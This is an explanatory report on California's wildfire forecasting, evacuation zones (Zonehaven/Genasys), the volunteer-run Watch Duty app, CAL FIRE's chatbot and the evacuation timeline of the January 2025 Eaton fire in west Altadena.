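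Fire spread between houses is harder to model than a grass fire because it depends on building materials and on the density and arrangement of the houses. Headwaters Economics' *Wildfire Risk Indices* (2025) notes that data on these features are limited and that most wildfire risk models omit spread between buildings. Some researchers have responded by combining two kinds of model. *An offline coupling of fire spread models* describes a simulation of the Marshall fire that used one program for open land and another for the community. To study how one building ignites the next, researchers ran experiments that exposed a test house to a burning shed and used the results to build a probabilistic model, according to the Fire Safety Research Institute's *Journal Article Presents Modeling of Wind-Driven Building-to-Building Fire Spread* (2026).

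In April 2026 Technosylva (2026) announced major improvements to its urban fire model, including 12 fuel types for built-up areas and a machine learning estimate of expected building losses, based on features such as a building's age. The company said its approach had overcome a major obstacle, the small number of past urban fires. It gave no error rates in the announcement, so fire chiefs had little basis for deciding how much to trust the new maps.

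In *Future Directions and Considerations of Modeling Wildfire Risk*, Riggs, Bach and colleagues (2025) found that developers of the models insurers use to estimate losses often conceal their assumptions and data, and that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing the models. These models estimate long-term risk, but live forecasts would also benefit from shared tests. The state could assemble a public set of past fires, including several that burned through towns, and require companies to publish their results on those fires before it buys their software.

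### Do the tools keep fires small?

In Government Technology's *New Simulation Technology Helps Get the Jump on Wildfires*, a CAL FIRE spokesperson says that the software does in minutes what once took analysts hours or days, and that fire managers use it to position crews, choose fire lines and plan evacuations with sheriffs. In Good Morning America's *Artificial intelligence has 'revolutionized' modern firefighting*, CAL FIRE's SeLegue says that cameras have reduced the hours staff spend watching for smoke from remote ridges.

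These accounts are good evidence that the tools save time, but much weaker evidence that more fires stay small or more people escape. CAL FIRE says 95% of its fires stay within 10 acres, but the state also hired many more firefighters and nearly doubled its fire protection budget over roughly the same period. Better forecasts, faster dispatch and larger crews could each explain an improvement.

Four units got Technosylva's software on July 31, 2020, half of all units were due to have it by October, and the rest by the end of the year. Researchers could use this staggered rollout to separate these effects by comparing how often fires escaped in units with and without the software, allowing for weather and staffing. But because crews already stop about 97% of fires, a study would need about 17,000 fires in each group, more than California records in two years, to have an 80% chance of detecting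 a rise to 97.5%.

Testing how the score affects dispatch decisions would take fewer fires. Dispatch supervisors could watch recordings of past incidents and write down what they would send, first without the score and then with it. Researchers could then compare both answers with what each fire turned out to need. This would show whether the score improves dispatches, or whether supervisors mostly ignore it or follow it when it is wrong. Because the test would use recordings, it would not delay help to a real fire.

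Jason Fallon, intelligence chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, is also cautious. Discussing research on using machine learning to divide crews among several fires, he told Axios that it could help but "I don't think we know yet to what degree." He added that a model might not account for people at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to evacuate. A local officer might know about them, so it makes sense to leave the final decision with people even if the forecasts improve.

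### What CAL FIRE added in 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2026 ALERTCalifornia had 1,260 cameras, 915 of which could detect smoke automatically, and CAL FIRE planned to add another 200 that year. In October 2025 SeLegue estimated that the network covered 80% to 85% of the state and would need about 2,000 cameras to cover the rest.

CAL FIRE also joined an early-adopter program for FireSat, a group of satellites designed to detect fires as small as 5 by 5 meters. Three launched in June 2026, bringing the total in orbit to four, and the agency was planning how to use their data. The full system of more than 50 satellites should provide new images about every 20 minutes, less often than FireGuard but in far more detail. That detail could help a simulation start from the right side of a road or ridge. The state also released its first complete set of three-dimensional laser maps in 2025, which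 could improve the vegetation data used in the predictions.

Some of the most useful forecasts come before a fire starts. California combines weather, fuel and fire behavior forecasts to decide where to place crews ahead of dangerous days. StateScoop reports that by the summer of 2026, Cal OES had approved requests for these early placements in 20 counties that year, involving more than 1,400 people and 213 pieces of equipment. An engine already stationed nearby can respond even if smoke or wind prevents anyone from mapping the fire.

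The 21 data specialists in CAL FIRE's local units can also run Technosylva's software in an "exposure mode". Like a trigger boundary calculation, this mode estimates how long a nearby fire would take to reach a community. In its slides for the National Academies briefing, the agency suggests using the mode to find trigger points for decisions or notifications.

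## Evacuation zones drawn in advance: from Zonehaven to Genasys Protect

A fire forecast protects people only if officials can quickly tell them which areas to evacuate. Describing an area in words during a fire takes time, and residents may misunderstand the description. Zones drawn and named in advance avoid much of this delay and confusion. Most California counties now keep their zones on a commercial online map, first called Zonehaven and now Genasys Protect.

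### Zones on paper in the Camp Fire

Paradise already had evacuation zones when the Camp Fire reached it on November 8, 2018. *A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually thorough plan. It ran to more than 200 pages and divided the town into 14 zones, with 19 more in the surrounding area. For each of the 14, planners had listed the exit routes, the posts for police and flaggers, and the barricades and cones needed. The county had mailed zone maps to residents in April 2018. In a 2016 drill, more than 100 responders had practiced for a wildfire, and the town had rehearsed making all lanes outbound on a stretch of Skyway, its main road.

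Planners designed Paradise's zones for evacuating part of the town at a time, because they knew the roads would jam if everyone left together. The town had seven outbound lanes. Evacuating the three zones along the eastern edge would put about 316 households on each lane, while evacuating the whole town put 1,588 on each.

The incident commander ordered evacuations for one group of zones at a time. The table shows when he ordered each zone evacuated, when someone first saw fire there, and when the sheriff's office or the town started automated phone calls.

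| Paradise zones | Commander's order | First fire seen | Automated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 07:46 | 07:49–07:50 | 07:57 |
| 14 | 07:46 | 08:47 | 07:57 |
| 2 and 7 | 08:01 | 08:00–08:15 | 08:32 |
| 13 | 08:01 | 09:00 | 08:32 |
| 5 | 08:49 | 08:43 | 08:43 (warning), 09:09 (order) |
| 1 and 11 | 08:49 | 08:30–08:31 | 08:43–08:46 (warning), after 16:00 (order) |
| 4 and 9 | 08:49 | 08:41 | none recorded |

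Zones 3 and 8 got their evacuation order three or four minutes before the fire arrived, and the calls started several minutes later. In the last five zones, the fire arrived before the commander's order.

Agencies also lost track of which zones were under an evacuation order. At 08:01 the commander put everything west of zones 2, 7 and 13 on a warning without listing the zones. Two minutes later the county's fire dispatch center told the Paradise police that the whole town had to evacuate. At 08:14 the town posted on Facebook that its remaining zones were only under a warning. When the commander ordered more zones to evacuate at 08:49, he did not know that police and dispatchers had already spent 46 minutes telling people there to leave. The town first posted that every zone was under an order at 12:48, after the fire had forced the town's emergency operations center to move to Chico.

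Callers to 911 also got conflicting advice. At 07:49 a county operator told someone in Zone 7 to leave immediately. Three minutes later a Paradise police operator told a caller nearby, in Zone 6, to stay close to the phone, and by 07:57 there was fire in Zone 6.

The automated calls reached few people. They went through CodeRED, a commercial service that residents had to register for, and fewer than 40% of people in Paradise had registered. The county and town called 20,926 numbers, and people answered at 6,573 of them, or at most 17% of the population of Paradise and neighboring Magalia. Officials had no sirens and did not send a Wireless Emergency Alert.

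Drives that normally took 25 minutes took several hours. Between 08:00 and 14:15, fire closed at least two of the four main roads out of Paradise 68% of the time. Some traffic jams began more than 15 km from town, where the evacuation routes merged with other highways.

Maranghides and colleagues still consider zones perhaps the only way to control an evacuation of this size. They credit the 2016 drill with helping agencies communicate and reverse the traffic lanes. For future fires, they want everyone involved to train with the same zone map and names. Butte County adopted new countywide zones in March 2022, and crews can load the maps into their vehicles' data systems.

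### One map for every agency

Zonehaven set out to get agencies working from the same information. Its slide presentation *Evacuation Management* describes the usual practice as choosing an area on a printed map during the fire, then passing it on by radio, phone, meetings and press releases. The company instead offered a single online map, which it called a "1 Click Platform". When an official changes a zone's status, firefighters, police, emergency managers and the public can all see the change.

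Each zone has its own code. BOU-E009, for example, is an area near downtown Boulder Creek, in Santa Cruz County, according to Horner's *Deep in the Zonehaven*. A crew from another county can find the zone from its code without knowing local place names. Residents can type their address into a public page to find their zone and see whether it is under an evacuation warning or order.

Genasys, a San Diego company that sells emergency communication systems, later acquired Zonehaven, according to the City of Grass Valley's *Know Your Zone*. The company's platform has Genasys EVAC for zones and Genasys ALERT for messages.

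In a letter to a member of Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) explained how it uses EVAC and ALERT. Field commanders look at the EVAC map and request an evacuation by zone name. Emergency management staff then select those zones in ALERT, which uses the zone outlines as the target area for the message. ALERT can send a Wireless Emergency Alert through IPAWS, or texts, emails and calls to people who have registered and to some landlines. Before the county had zones, staff drew each target area by hand and moved files between several systems, a method the county calls "highly subjective, time-consuming, and prone to errors."

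A change on the EVAC map doesn't sound an alarm on every phone in the zone, so someone still has to send an alert. San Mateo County tells residents that the zone map "isn't an alert and warning system," although its app notifies users when their zone's status changes. Agencies can buy the map and the alert system from different companies. Grass Valley, for example, uses Genasys zones with CodeRED alerts. In Yolo County, Alert Yolo sends the first notice and EVAC provides later updates (Yolo County, 2024).

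### How planners draw a zone

Zonehaven's software begins with the road network and looks for intersections and choke points where traffic could jam. It also uses maps of subdivisions, streams and railroads, estimates of how much vegetation could burn, and records of how people have used the area. It then produces preliminary zones, which local agencies revise and approve. Zonehaven's co-founder, Charlie Crocker, told Horner that local staff may know of a dirt road missing from the map or a gate that offers another way out.

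Drawing the zones can take months. It did in Shasta County, where public safety agencies, the county's mapping team and the company worked together (Shasta County Sheriff's Office's *Genasys Protect now in Shasta County*). In San Diego County, a group of emergency managers, police and fire officials used freeways, lakes, mountains and neighborhoods as boundaries, according to the County News Center. KPBS's *County officials say new mapping software will streamline emergency evacuations* (2024) reports that population density also mattered.

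The hardest choice is how large to make the zones. Suppose a town 6 km wide and 4 km deep has 24,000 evenly spread residents, and a forecast shows fire reaching the easternmost 1.5 km, where 6,000 people live.

| Zone size | Zones in town | Zones to order out | People ordered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km × 4 km | 2 | 1 | 12,000 |
| 1 km × 1 km | 24 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 500 m × 500 m | 96 | 24 | 6,000 |

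The smallest zones avoid sending anyone out unnecessarily, but officials have to choose 24 of them and keep track of their status. Zones this small also leave no margin for error, so if the fire burns 500 meters farther west than forecast, it will reach 2,000 people who have not been ordered to leave. The 1 km zones would already have included them. Forecasts are often wrong by more than 500 meters, so very small zones make an evacuation look more precise than it is. Paradise had about 1,900 people per zone, and its commander still found it easier to refer to everything west of a line than to list the zones.

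Small zones do allow officials to evacuate a town in stages. Xie, Kinsey and colleagues (2024), in *WUI-PEM*, propose a simple way to decide which zones should go first. Each zone's share of the risk is

risk share = (1 ÷ its distance from the fire) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ distance for all zones).

In their example, four zones are 1.5, 4, 4 and 6 km from the fire, which gives them shares of 0.50, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.13. Planners then simulate the traffic from each zone and time the departures so that the roads are neither empty nor jammed. The method needs no fire model, but it ignores the wind. A zone 4 km downwind may need to be evacuated before one 1.5 km upwind, so the researchers recommend a fire simulation where one is available. They also advise merging a very small zone with a neighbor at a similar distance from the fire.

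Zone edges usually follow roads, rivers or city limits because these are easy to describe and recognize. But people may think the danger stops at the edge, as with Australia's red maps. Families on one side of a street may be ordered to leave while those on the other hear nothing. Lake Avenue in Altadena was such an edge during the Eaton fire. As a precaution, officials could issue warnings for neighboring zones whenever they order a zone to evacuate, unless they have good reason to think the fire cannot reach those neighbors.

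Vague boundaries also lead people to leave without a mandatory order, which adds traffic to roads that people in greater danger need. *Review of California Wildfire Evacuations from 2017 to 2019* (Wong, Broader and Shaheen, 2020) reports surveys of people affected by three sets of fires. Among those who had received no mandatory order, between 29% and 75% left anyway. The review recommends clear geographical boundaries to reduce these "shadow evacuations". The surveys were small, with 79 to 284 respondents each, and some of the people who left without an order probably had good reason to, especially in fires where warnings came late.

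### Does the software save time?

Genasys (2024), the company's brochure for EVAC, carries the slogan "From Hours to Minutes." The company promises to cut response times by 90% in one part of the brochure and by 80% in another, but doesn't explain which response times it measured, where, or what it compared them with.

The best outside figure comes from the McChrystal Group, which found that the relay from command post to public took 20 to 30 minutes in the Palisades fire, down from 30 to 60 minutes. That reduction of roughly a third to a half is valuable in a fast fire, but it is far less than 80%. The figure also covers the whole relay, including phone calls between staff, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the zones.

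The first large test of Zonehaven was the CZU Lightning Complex, a group of fires that started on August 16, 2020, and burned 86,509 acres in San Mateo and Santa Cruz counties. The company had been running trials for about 18 months when the fires started, and it opened its public site two or three months earlier than planned. CAL FIRE's *CZU Lightning Complex Incident Update* (2020) directed residents to the site for the official evacuation map. Zonehaven's slides show one zone under evacuation on August 18 and 134 on August 23.

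During the fires, several agencies ran a very large evacuation from one map. Nobody has published a comparison with paper maps, so it is not known whether people left sooner than they otherwise would have. The agencies also had much more time to coordinate than those in Paradise did, because the fires spread over five days. Genasys quotes a San Mateo battalion chief who valued seeing at once how many people and buildings were in the affected zones. Those counts are useful for planning shelters and traffic control, but the quote is a customer's testimonial in an advertisement.

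A shared map could have prevented some of the confusion during the Camp Fire. If the dispatch center had marked all of Paradise as under an order at 08:03, the commander could have seen the change, and the town would have had no reason to post a contradictory message 11 minutes later. Zone 6 would have stood out as the only gap in a group of colored zones. But the map would not have given Zone 8 more than three minutes between the commander's order and the fire, made room for more cars on Skyway, or reached people who had not registered for calls.

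Agencies could measure the benefit in drills. Two teams could receive the same fire scenario, one with the online map and one with paper, while an observer records how long each team takes to send a correct alert and how many zones it misses. Lamorinda, east of Oakland, could run this test during its annual evacuation and alerting exercise, the third of which Genasys supported. The results would depend on how well staff knew the software. Los Angeles County found after the January 2025 fires that its training was under strain (Nicchitta, 2025, *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*).

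### How many residents know their zone?

It is unclear what share of Californians know their zone. In 2020 Crocker admitted that his company had not had time to teach people their zones before the CZU fires, and that a campaign the year before would have been better. San Mateo County started its "Know Your Zone" campaign only after those fires, asking residents to look up which of more than 300 zones they lived in (San Mateo County).

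A Wireless Emergency Alert holds at most 360 characters and cannot include a map. A zone code such as BOU-E009 saves space but means nothing to people who have never looked it up, including most visitors. Los Angeles County therefore adds a description of the place, a link to an online map, or both. The link doesn't help someone whose phone has lost its data connection, so the description is safer when there is room for only one.

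A county could test how well its campaign worked by showing residents a sample alert and asking whether it applied to them. That would be a better measure than counting app downloads or asking people whether they had heard of the zones.

Zone codes may work better for telling people when they can go home. Evacuees usually have time to look up a code by then, and San Mateo County considers this one of the map's greatest uses. In the surveys by Wong and colleagues, only 22% to 33% of respondents had received official information about returning. After the CZU fires, San Mateo County lifted the last of its warnings by listing 11 zone codes (Durand, 2020, *CZU lightning complex evacuation warnings have been removed*).

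### Relying on one supplier

By July 2024, 37 of California's 58 counties had chosen EVAC, according to a Genasys press release (2024). In April 2026 the company announced contracts with San Jose, Palo Alto, Milpitas and Burbank, among others, and said its systems covered more than 25.5 million Californians, about two-thirds of the state's population (BriefGlance, *California Expands High-Tech Emergency Alert System with Genasys*, 2026). Having one supplier is useful when fires cross county lines, because neighboring agencies can use the same map and the same style of code.

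It also gives the company power over a public safety service. In June 2023, in the middle of fire season, Genasys renamed Zonehaven's public map Genasys Protect, although residents had spent several years learning the old name. The Lake County Sheriff's Office and other agencies had fought the change "at every turn" because they feared it would confuse the public, a spokesperson said in *Zonehaven AWARE changing name to Genasys Protect* (Larson, 2023), but they could not stop it. The zone names and numbers stayed the same, Larson (2023) reported a few days later in *New details reported about Zonehaven AWARE name change*.

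A supplier can also run into financial or technical trouble. Genasys reported positive operating income for the quarter ending in September 2025, its first in seven quarters. The earlier results do not mean the company is about to fail, but counties need to know what would happen to their maps if it did.

After a misdirected alert on January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County had the state send its Wireless Emergency Alerts as a backup for almost three weeks, then returned to Genasys on January 30. County staff still had to define each target area and agree on the wording with the state's warning center. The state can do this for any county, so phone alerts can continue if ALERT fails. Replacing the zone map would be harder unless the county kept its own copy of the boundaries and had practiced using it.

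Counties have alternatives to Genasys. Perimeter's *Simplify evacuation* advertises a rival platform and quotes satisfied officials from the city of Lodi and the Merced County sheriff's office. Yolo County, however, replaced its own zone program with Genasys's EVAC in November 2024.

Since 2025, the clearest trend has been toward adopting zones. Until San Joaquin County introduced them in October 2026, it had always described evacuation areas in words, according to Cedar News' *San Joaquin County unveils evacuation zone system for clearer emergency alerts* (2026). Los Angeles County is concentrating on staffing. Its three-year plan, published in December 2025, begins by adding emergency management coordinators, partly to handle alerts and to staff the emergency operations center and the Watch Center, the county's round-the-clock duty office.

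## Watch Duty and other volunteer-run fire apps since 2021

Watch Duty is a free phone app that shows wildfires, evacuation zones and a running log of updates on one map. A nonprofit from Sonoma County, California, runs it, and volunteers who listen to emergency radio do much of the reporting. The nonprofit cannot order evacuations, but during the January 2025 fires, adults in Los Angeles County were as likely to get information from a fire-tracking app as from the county fire department.

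John Mills, a software engineer, co-founded Watch Duty in 2021. When the Walbridge fire threatened his home the year before, he spent hours each day searching Facebook and Twitter for news, according to Watch Duty (2021). ABC News' *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions* (2026) reports that he came to rely on volunteers who listened to radio scanners during fires and posted what they heard. Rumors and unrelated posts could make their updates hard to find, so he recruited fellow engineers and some of these volunteers to build an app.

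### From a radio call to a phone notification

When someone reports a fire to 911, Watch Duty's automated monitoring picks up the dispatch and alerts the team on Slack, a workplace chat program. People who cover the area listen to the local fire channels and check cameras, satellite data and official announcements. "Contributors" gather information and pass it to "reporters" to publish, according to a recruiting post, *Watch Duty Wildfire Reporting App*.

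The team then waits for the first crew at the scene to describe the fire, according to Watch Duty's website. A reporter sends users a notification if the crew radios that three acres are burning toward houses, for example, but doesn't need to if the crew finds only a smoldering fence post. Reporters keep posting updates until the fire no longer threatens life or property.

Waiting for the crew filters out false alarms but loses time in a fast fire. In the Camp Fire, it would have delayed the notification by 13 minutes. The notification can sound on a silenced phone, but it reaches only people who have installed the app and turned on alerts for that county.

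Watch Duty's *Code of Conduct* puts accuracy ahead of speed. Reporters must discuss information internally before they publish it, and they may not post hearsay, opinion or victims' names. Each fact has to come from a source such as a radio transmission, a firefighter or a sheriff. Figures for containment, the share of a fire's edge that crews have secured, must be official. New volunteers go through a panel interview, a background check and training, according to Watch Duty's *Help Protect Communities*.

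Trained people write Watch Duty's updates, so the service calls itself "not crowdsourced", but some of the information they use comes from the public. ABC News lists users' content among the sources that reporters check, and owners of Ring home cameras can now choose to share their images with Watch Duty. Masters of Scale's *Watch Duty's toughest fire season yet* calls the Ring partnership controversial.

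Watch Duty uses artificial intelligence in a supporting role. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes tools that detect smoke in images and extract information from officials' emails and PDFs. A team of Google fellows was also building a system to transcribe radio traffic. A person writes every alert, and the report calls relying completely on automation "dangerous". If a transcript had "east" where a captain said "west", an automatic alert could put the fire on the wrong side of a town.

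### Growth and income

Watch Duty grew rapidly in 2025, according to mostly self-reported figures. The 2024 user figure comes from Firehouse's *Watch Duty App Gains 600K Users in One Day*, and the 2024 numbers of reporters and volunteers are calculated from the increases in the annual report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly active users | 7.2 million | 16.8 million |
| Page views | 512 million | 1.17 billion |
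| Paid reporters | 11 | 26 |
| Volunteers | 179 | 292 |
| Professional memberships | 3,500 | 24,099 |

By June 2026, Watch Duty had more than 20 million users. It covered 22 states during the Los Angeles fires, expanded to all 50 in December 2025, and began covering floods in June 2026.

The nonprofit took in about $11.4 million in 2025, split almost evenly between memberships and donations. Nearly $3 million of the $5.63 million in donations came in January, during and after the Los Angeles fires, so a quiet fire year could bring in much less. Membership income should be steadier. A basic membership costs $25 a year and adds features such as flight tracking, according to the California State Senate. At that price, the 111,124 basic members would bring in about $2.8 million, roughly half of all membership income. Professional users would account for the other half, although they make up only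 18% of members.

In mid-2025 Watch Duty began selling a version for teams that lets customers add their own data to its map. Within about six months it had contracts worth $1 million a year. Its customers included the Orange County Fire Authority, Verizon and the power company PG&E. First responders can also see the WIFIRE laboratory's forecasts of how fires will spread.

Selling to utilities creates a possible conflict of interest for Watch Duty, because their equipment can start the fires it reports on, as PG&E's did with the Camp Fire. The ban on speculation limits the problem by barring reporters from guessing at the cause of any fire. But the nonprofit planned to spend $13.3 million in 2026, more than twice its 2025 budget, and will depend more on utilities if donations fall.

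### Why people used it in the Los Angeles fires

Estimates of how many people used the app in January 2025 differ. Watch Duty's *Tested by fire, trusted by millions* (2025) gives more than 8 million in a single week, while ABC News gives more than 2.5 million. The lower figure may count only new users, because Fox 11's *Watch Duty* reports about 2.5 million of them in the first seven days.

The independent *Wildfire Survey* (Thomas, Sandlin and Steigerwald, 2025) polled 1,360 Los Angeles County adults in February and March 2025 and weighted their answers to match the county's population. The table shows where people got information about the fires.

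| Source | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Local TV news | 52% |
| Social media | 38% |
| Watch Duty or another fire-tracking app | 25% |
| Los Angeles County Fire Department | 25% |
| City of Los Angeles Fire Department | 21% |
| CAL FIRE | 16% |
| County sheriff | 11% |

A quarter of the county's adults is about 2 million people. If Watch Duty's count of 8 million is right, most of its users that week were probably children or people outside the county, such as relatives following the fires. In the survey, twice as many people used local television as used the app.

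Part of Watch Duty's appeal was that one app replaced many, combining evacuation zones from different authorities with shelter locations and weather warnings. *Flawed emergency alert systems meant to warn residents lagged* (Keller, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who signed up for the county's alerts were then sent to a list of 57 links for other local systems. The city and the sheriff also had their own systems.

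Watch Duty also explained what was happening. Susan Lee Streets, who lived in west Altadena, had signed up for a local alert service, but had received no alert for her neighborhood when her family left at about 10 p.m. She told Keller and colleagues that they had almost gone to sleep, and would have understood the danger better if someone had told them that buildings were burning. Jodi and Jeff Moreno had followed a neighborhood app, where some people said they were leaving and others said they were staying. Both families later downloaded Watch Duty to get more information.

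Watch Duty's updates give people reasons to believe an official evacuation order. Tricia Wachtendorf, who directs the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, told Keller and colleagues that people have to hear, understand, believe, personalize and confirm a warning before they act. A map showing the fire two streets away helps with the last three. By the end of that week, official alerts had lost some credibility because of mistaken messages, and many residents were relying on Watch Duty instead, according to PBS's *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades fire*.

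Some people left earlier because of the app. Matt Blea of Altadena, whose home was destroyed in the Eaton fire, downloaded it on a friend's advice on the evening of January 7 and told ABC News that it influenced him to leave "sooner than later". But people who download a fire app during a fire are already worried, and many might have left early anyway.

### Is it faster than an official alert?

Nobody seems to have measured and published how Watch Duty's notices compare with official orders in particular fires. Pete Curran, a retired firefighter who works for Watch Duty as a meteorologist, told ABC News that the app can sometimes be faster than local agencies because its reporters only have to watch and listen, while the agencies are also running the response. This is plausible because a reporter can post a captain's radio message within minutes, without the relay that slowed the county's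 alerts in the Palisades fire.

The advantage applies only to news about the fire. Watch Duty can't show an evacuation order before officials issue one. In west Altadena, where the order came hours after the first reports of burning houses, anyone who checked only the app's evacuation zones would have found no reason to leave. The written updates and the fire's position were more useful there, but users had to judge the danger themselves.

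A fair comparison would record when Watch Duty first described a threat to a neighborhood, when officials ordered people out and when the fire arrived. Keller and colleagues reconstructed the night of the Eaton fire from the app's data, recorded radio traffic, and state and federal records, so researchers could do the same for other fires. They should include fires where Watch Duty raised concern and nothing happened, because an app that notified everyone about every fire would always be early.

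### Errors without public authority

Watch Duty has admitted at least one serious mistake. On June 27, 2022, during the Roblar fire in Sonoma County, it reported the death of a man who had been trying to stop the fire with a skid steer, a small loader. One of its listeners had heard about the death on the radio. In a forum thread, *Watch Duty Org Looking for Scanner Help in WA, OR, CO*, a user objected that such news should wait for an official announcement and complained that an earlier report had gone unanswered. Watch Duty replied that it regretted the post and had immediately retracted it in the app and on social media.

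The man had died, so a rule against hearsay alone would not have prevented the mistake. The current code accepts radio traffic as a source and bans publishing victims' names, but it doesn't explicitly ban reporting an unannounced death. Even without a name, relatives could recognize a victim from the place and the machine.

It is unclear how often Watch Duty gets a fire's location or direction wrong. Watch Duty promises corrections in its code, but its annual report includes no error rate alongside the detailed figures for users, staff and money. A yearly count of corrections would help users and agencies decide how far to trust the app.

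Errors in Watch Duty's data can also affect other products that use it. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes a research app that takes fire perimeters and evacuation information from Watch Duty, notifies people near a fire and plans a route for them. If a perimeter is wrong or out of date, the route may lead toward the fire.

### When agencies encrypt their radios

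Encryption scrambles a radio signal so that only radios with the right key can play it. Agencies use it to keep personal details private and to stop criminals from listening to the police. It also prevents Watch Duty's reporters from listening. Government Technology's *Popular Wildfire App Highlights the Radio Encryption Dilemma* is about this conflict.

Losing access to police channels would hurt the apps' reporting even if fire channels stayed open. A fire captain may describe the flames on one channel while deputies discuss closed roads and evacuations on another. Reporters who heard only the fire channel would know where the fire was but might not learn that an escape route was blocked.

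The Roblar post made public a death that officials had not announced, which gives agencies an argument for encrypting their radio traffic. But encrypting all of it would remove the early information that people in Altadena wanted. Agencies could encrypt channels that carry medical or criminal details and leave fire operations open. They could also give information directly to Watch Duty, as several already do. An agency that does this could still withhold embarrassing information, however, such as a crew's unanswered request for an evacuation, which outsiders could hear live on open radio.

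### Who the app leaves out

An app helps only people who have a smartphone, a working connection and some reason to install it. The McChrystal Group's review of the Los Angeles fires listed Watch Duty alongside the county's opt-in services and noted that they don't help residents who don't know about them or don't sign up, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Los Angeles County found that older residents who weren't monitoring alerts because of a "digital divide" were at greater risk of evacuating late in the Eaton fire.

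Even after those fires and millions of downloads, many people may not use any such tool. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a very small study of Los Angeles County residents, found that 17 of 29 respondents used no wildfire app, website or alert system. Watch Duty was the most common answer among the other 12.

Coverage may be uneven too. Watch Duty had 292 volunteers and 26 paid reporters at the end of 2025, an average of about six people per state. Volunteers choose their own hours, with no formal minimum. A user in a state with few reporters may wrongly take a blank map to mean no fire is nearby.

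### Officials who rely on an unofficial app

Air tanker and helicopter pilots use Watch Duty, according to the California State Senate, and the growth in professional memberships suggests that many other responders do too. The app can help when a commander from one agency has no quick way to see another's evacuation zones. Fox 11's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that the McChrystal review found responders in the Los Angeles fires were using communication platforms that did not connect with each other.

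If a captain radios that fire has crossed a highway and a Watch Duty reporter posts it, an emergency manager who hears the call and then sees the post may think a second source has confirmed it. But the post only repeats the call, so if the captain was mistaken, both are wrong. Showing the source beside each update would reduce the risk of this mistake.

In the newspaper essay *No one should need the Watch Duty app*, Mills (2025) argued that the public should not have to depend on his app and called on officials to communicate better as fires approach. But the better the app works, the easier it is for a county to put off fixing its own alerts. Counties that include Watch Duty in their warning plans need a backup for it, as they do for Genasys.

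### CAL FIRE's chatbot

California launched an official chatbot, Ask CAL FIRE, in May 2025. It answers questions about preparing for wildfires and about current fires larger than 10 acres, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). It is available in 70 languages, compared with five for Watch Duty. Citibot, a South Carolina company, built the chatbot, which draws its answers from two CAL FIRE websites.

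When CalMatters, a California news outlet, tested the chatbot that June, it correctly listed active fires and did not invent any answers. But it used a six-day-old update to describe the Ranch fire as 50% contained, when the true figure was 85%. It listed supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag". It could not provide information about evacuation orders, and it only sometimes said that law enforcement issues them.

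Issac Sanchez, CAL FIRE's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect the agency's chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. He said a team of about four tested it before launch with questions they thought the public would ask, and that the agency was using real queries to improve it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that agencies should set performance standards before choosing a vendor. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, recommended having members of the public try such tools before launch, because people facing a fire will not stop to think about how to word a question.

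In an undated post promoting the chatbot, CAL FIRE tells people to follow their county sheriff and local emergency managers for evacuation orders. This is sound advice because an answer six days out of date could be deadly. But a resident who chose the chatbot for its 70 languages may not find the order in their language on the sheriff's website.

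## The Eaton fire of January 2025 and the evacuation of west Altadena

Lake Avenue runs north to south through Altadena, which lies at the foot of the San Gabriel Mountains just north of Pasadena. On January 7, 2025, people east of the avenue got their first orders to leave the Eaton fire at 7:26 p.m. Most people west of it got no evacuation alert until about 3:30 the next morning, and some waited until almost 6 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report identifies flaws in fire evacuations* (2025). The newspaper also reported that homes in west Altadena were already burning when the order went out, and that 18 of the fire's 19 deaths were there.

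Consultants, fire researchers and state auditors have studied that night. They agree on when most events happened but disagree on whether commanders could have acted sooner.

### The night by the clock

The table draws mainly on Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts*, which the consulting firm Citygate Associates wrote in 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts in the Eaton Canyon area |
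| 6:45 p.m. | Wind stops firefighting flights |
| 6:48 p.m. | The county tells 12 zones to be alert and monitor the fire |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, for seven zones reaching no farther west than Lake Avenue |
| 9:00 p.m. | Orders extend to another Altadena zone on the east side of Lake Avenue |
| 11:24–11:32 p.m. | The operations chief and the incident commander talk and text about evacuations |
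| 11:49 p.m. | A battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A deputy reports a house fire west of Lake Avenue, the first that damage records confirm |
| 2:18 a.m. | The command post hears by radio that the fire is moving west |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The command post sends a list of zones to the emergency operations center |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go to 13 zones west of Lake Avenue |
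| 5:13 a.m. | Satellite data show the main front one block west of Lake Avenue |

The National Weather Service had been forecasting the wind since December 31, and the county fire department kept its off-going shift on duty on January 7, which roughly doubled its available staff. But many of the region's crews were already fighting the Palisades fire, which had started that morning about 30 miles away.

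Citygate dates the grounding of all aircraft to 6:45 p.m., although its timeline shows a helicopter coordinator advising the commander at 6:54 and returning to base at 7:18. The coordinator's last advice was that the fire was pushing hard to the east, and after that commanders had no view of it from the air.

Lake Avenue became the western limit of the evacuation area early in the evening. Senior fire officers at the Palisades fire chose the first 12 evacuation zones, partly because the 1993 Kinneloa fire, which destroyed 196 buildings, had pushed east through the same foothills. For several hours the Eaton fire seemed to follow the same course. Houses were burning in Kinneloa Mesa by 8:40 p.m. and in Sierra Madre, farther east, before 11. But the Kinneloa fire had also developed a second front after its first push east, so commanders should have relied on it less than they did when judging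 the risk to the west.

Meanwhile, the Eaton fire was spreading west across the middle slopes of the mountains, out of sight of everyone below. At 11:20 p.m. the wind in Rubio Canyon, the next canyon to the west, shifted to line up with the canyon, so that it could drive flames and embers straight down toward Altadena.

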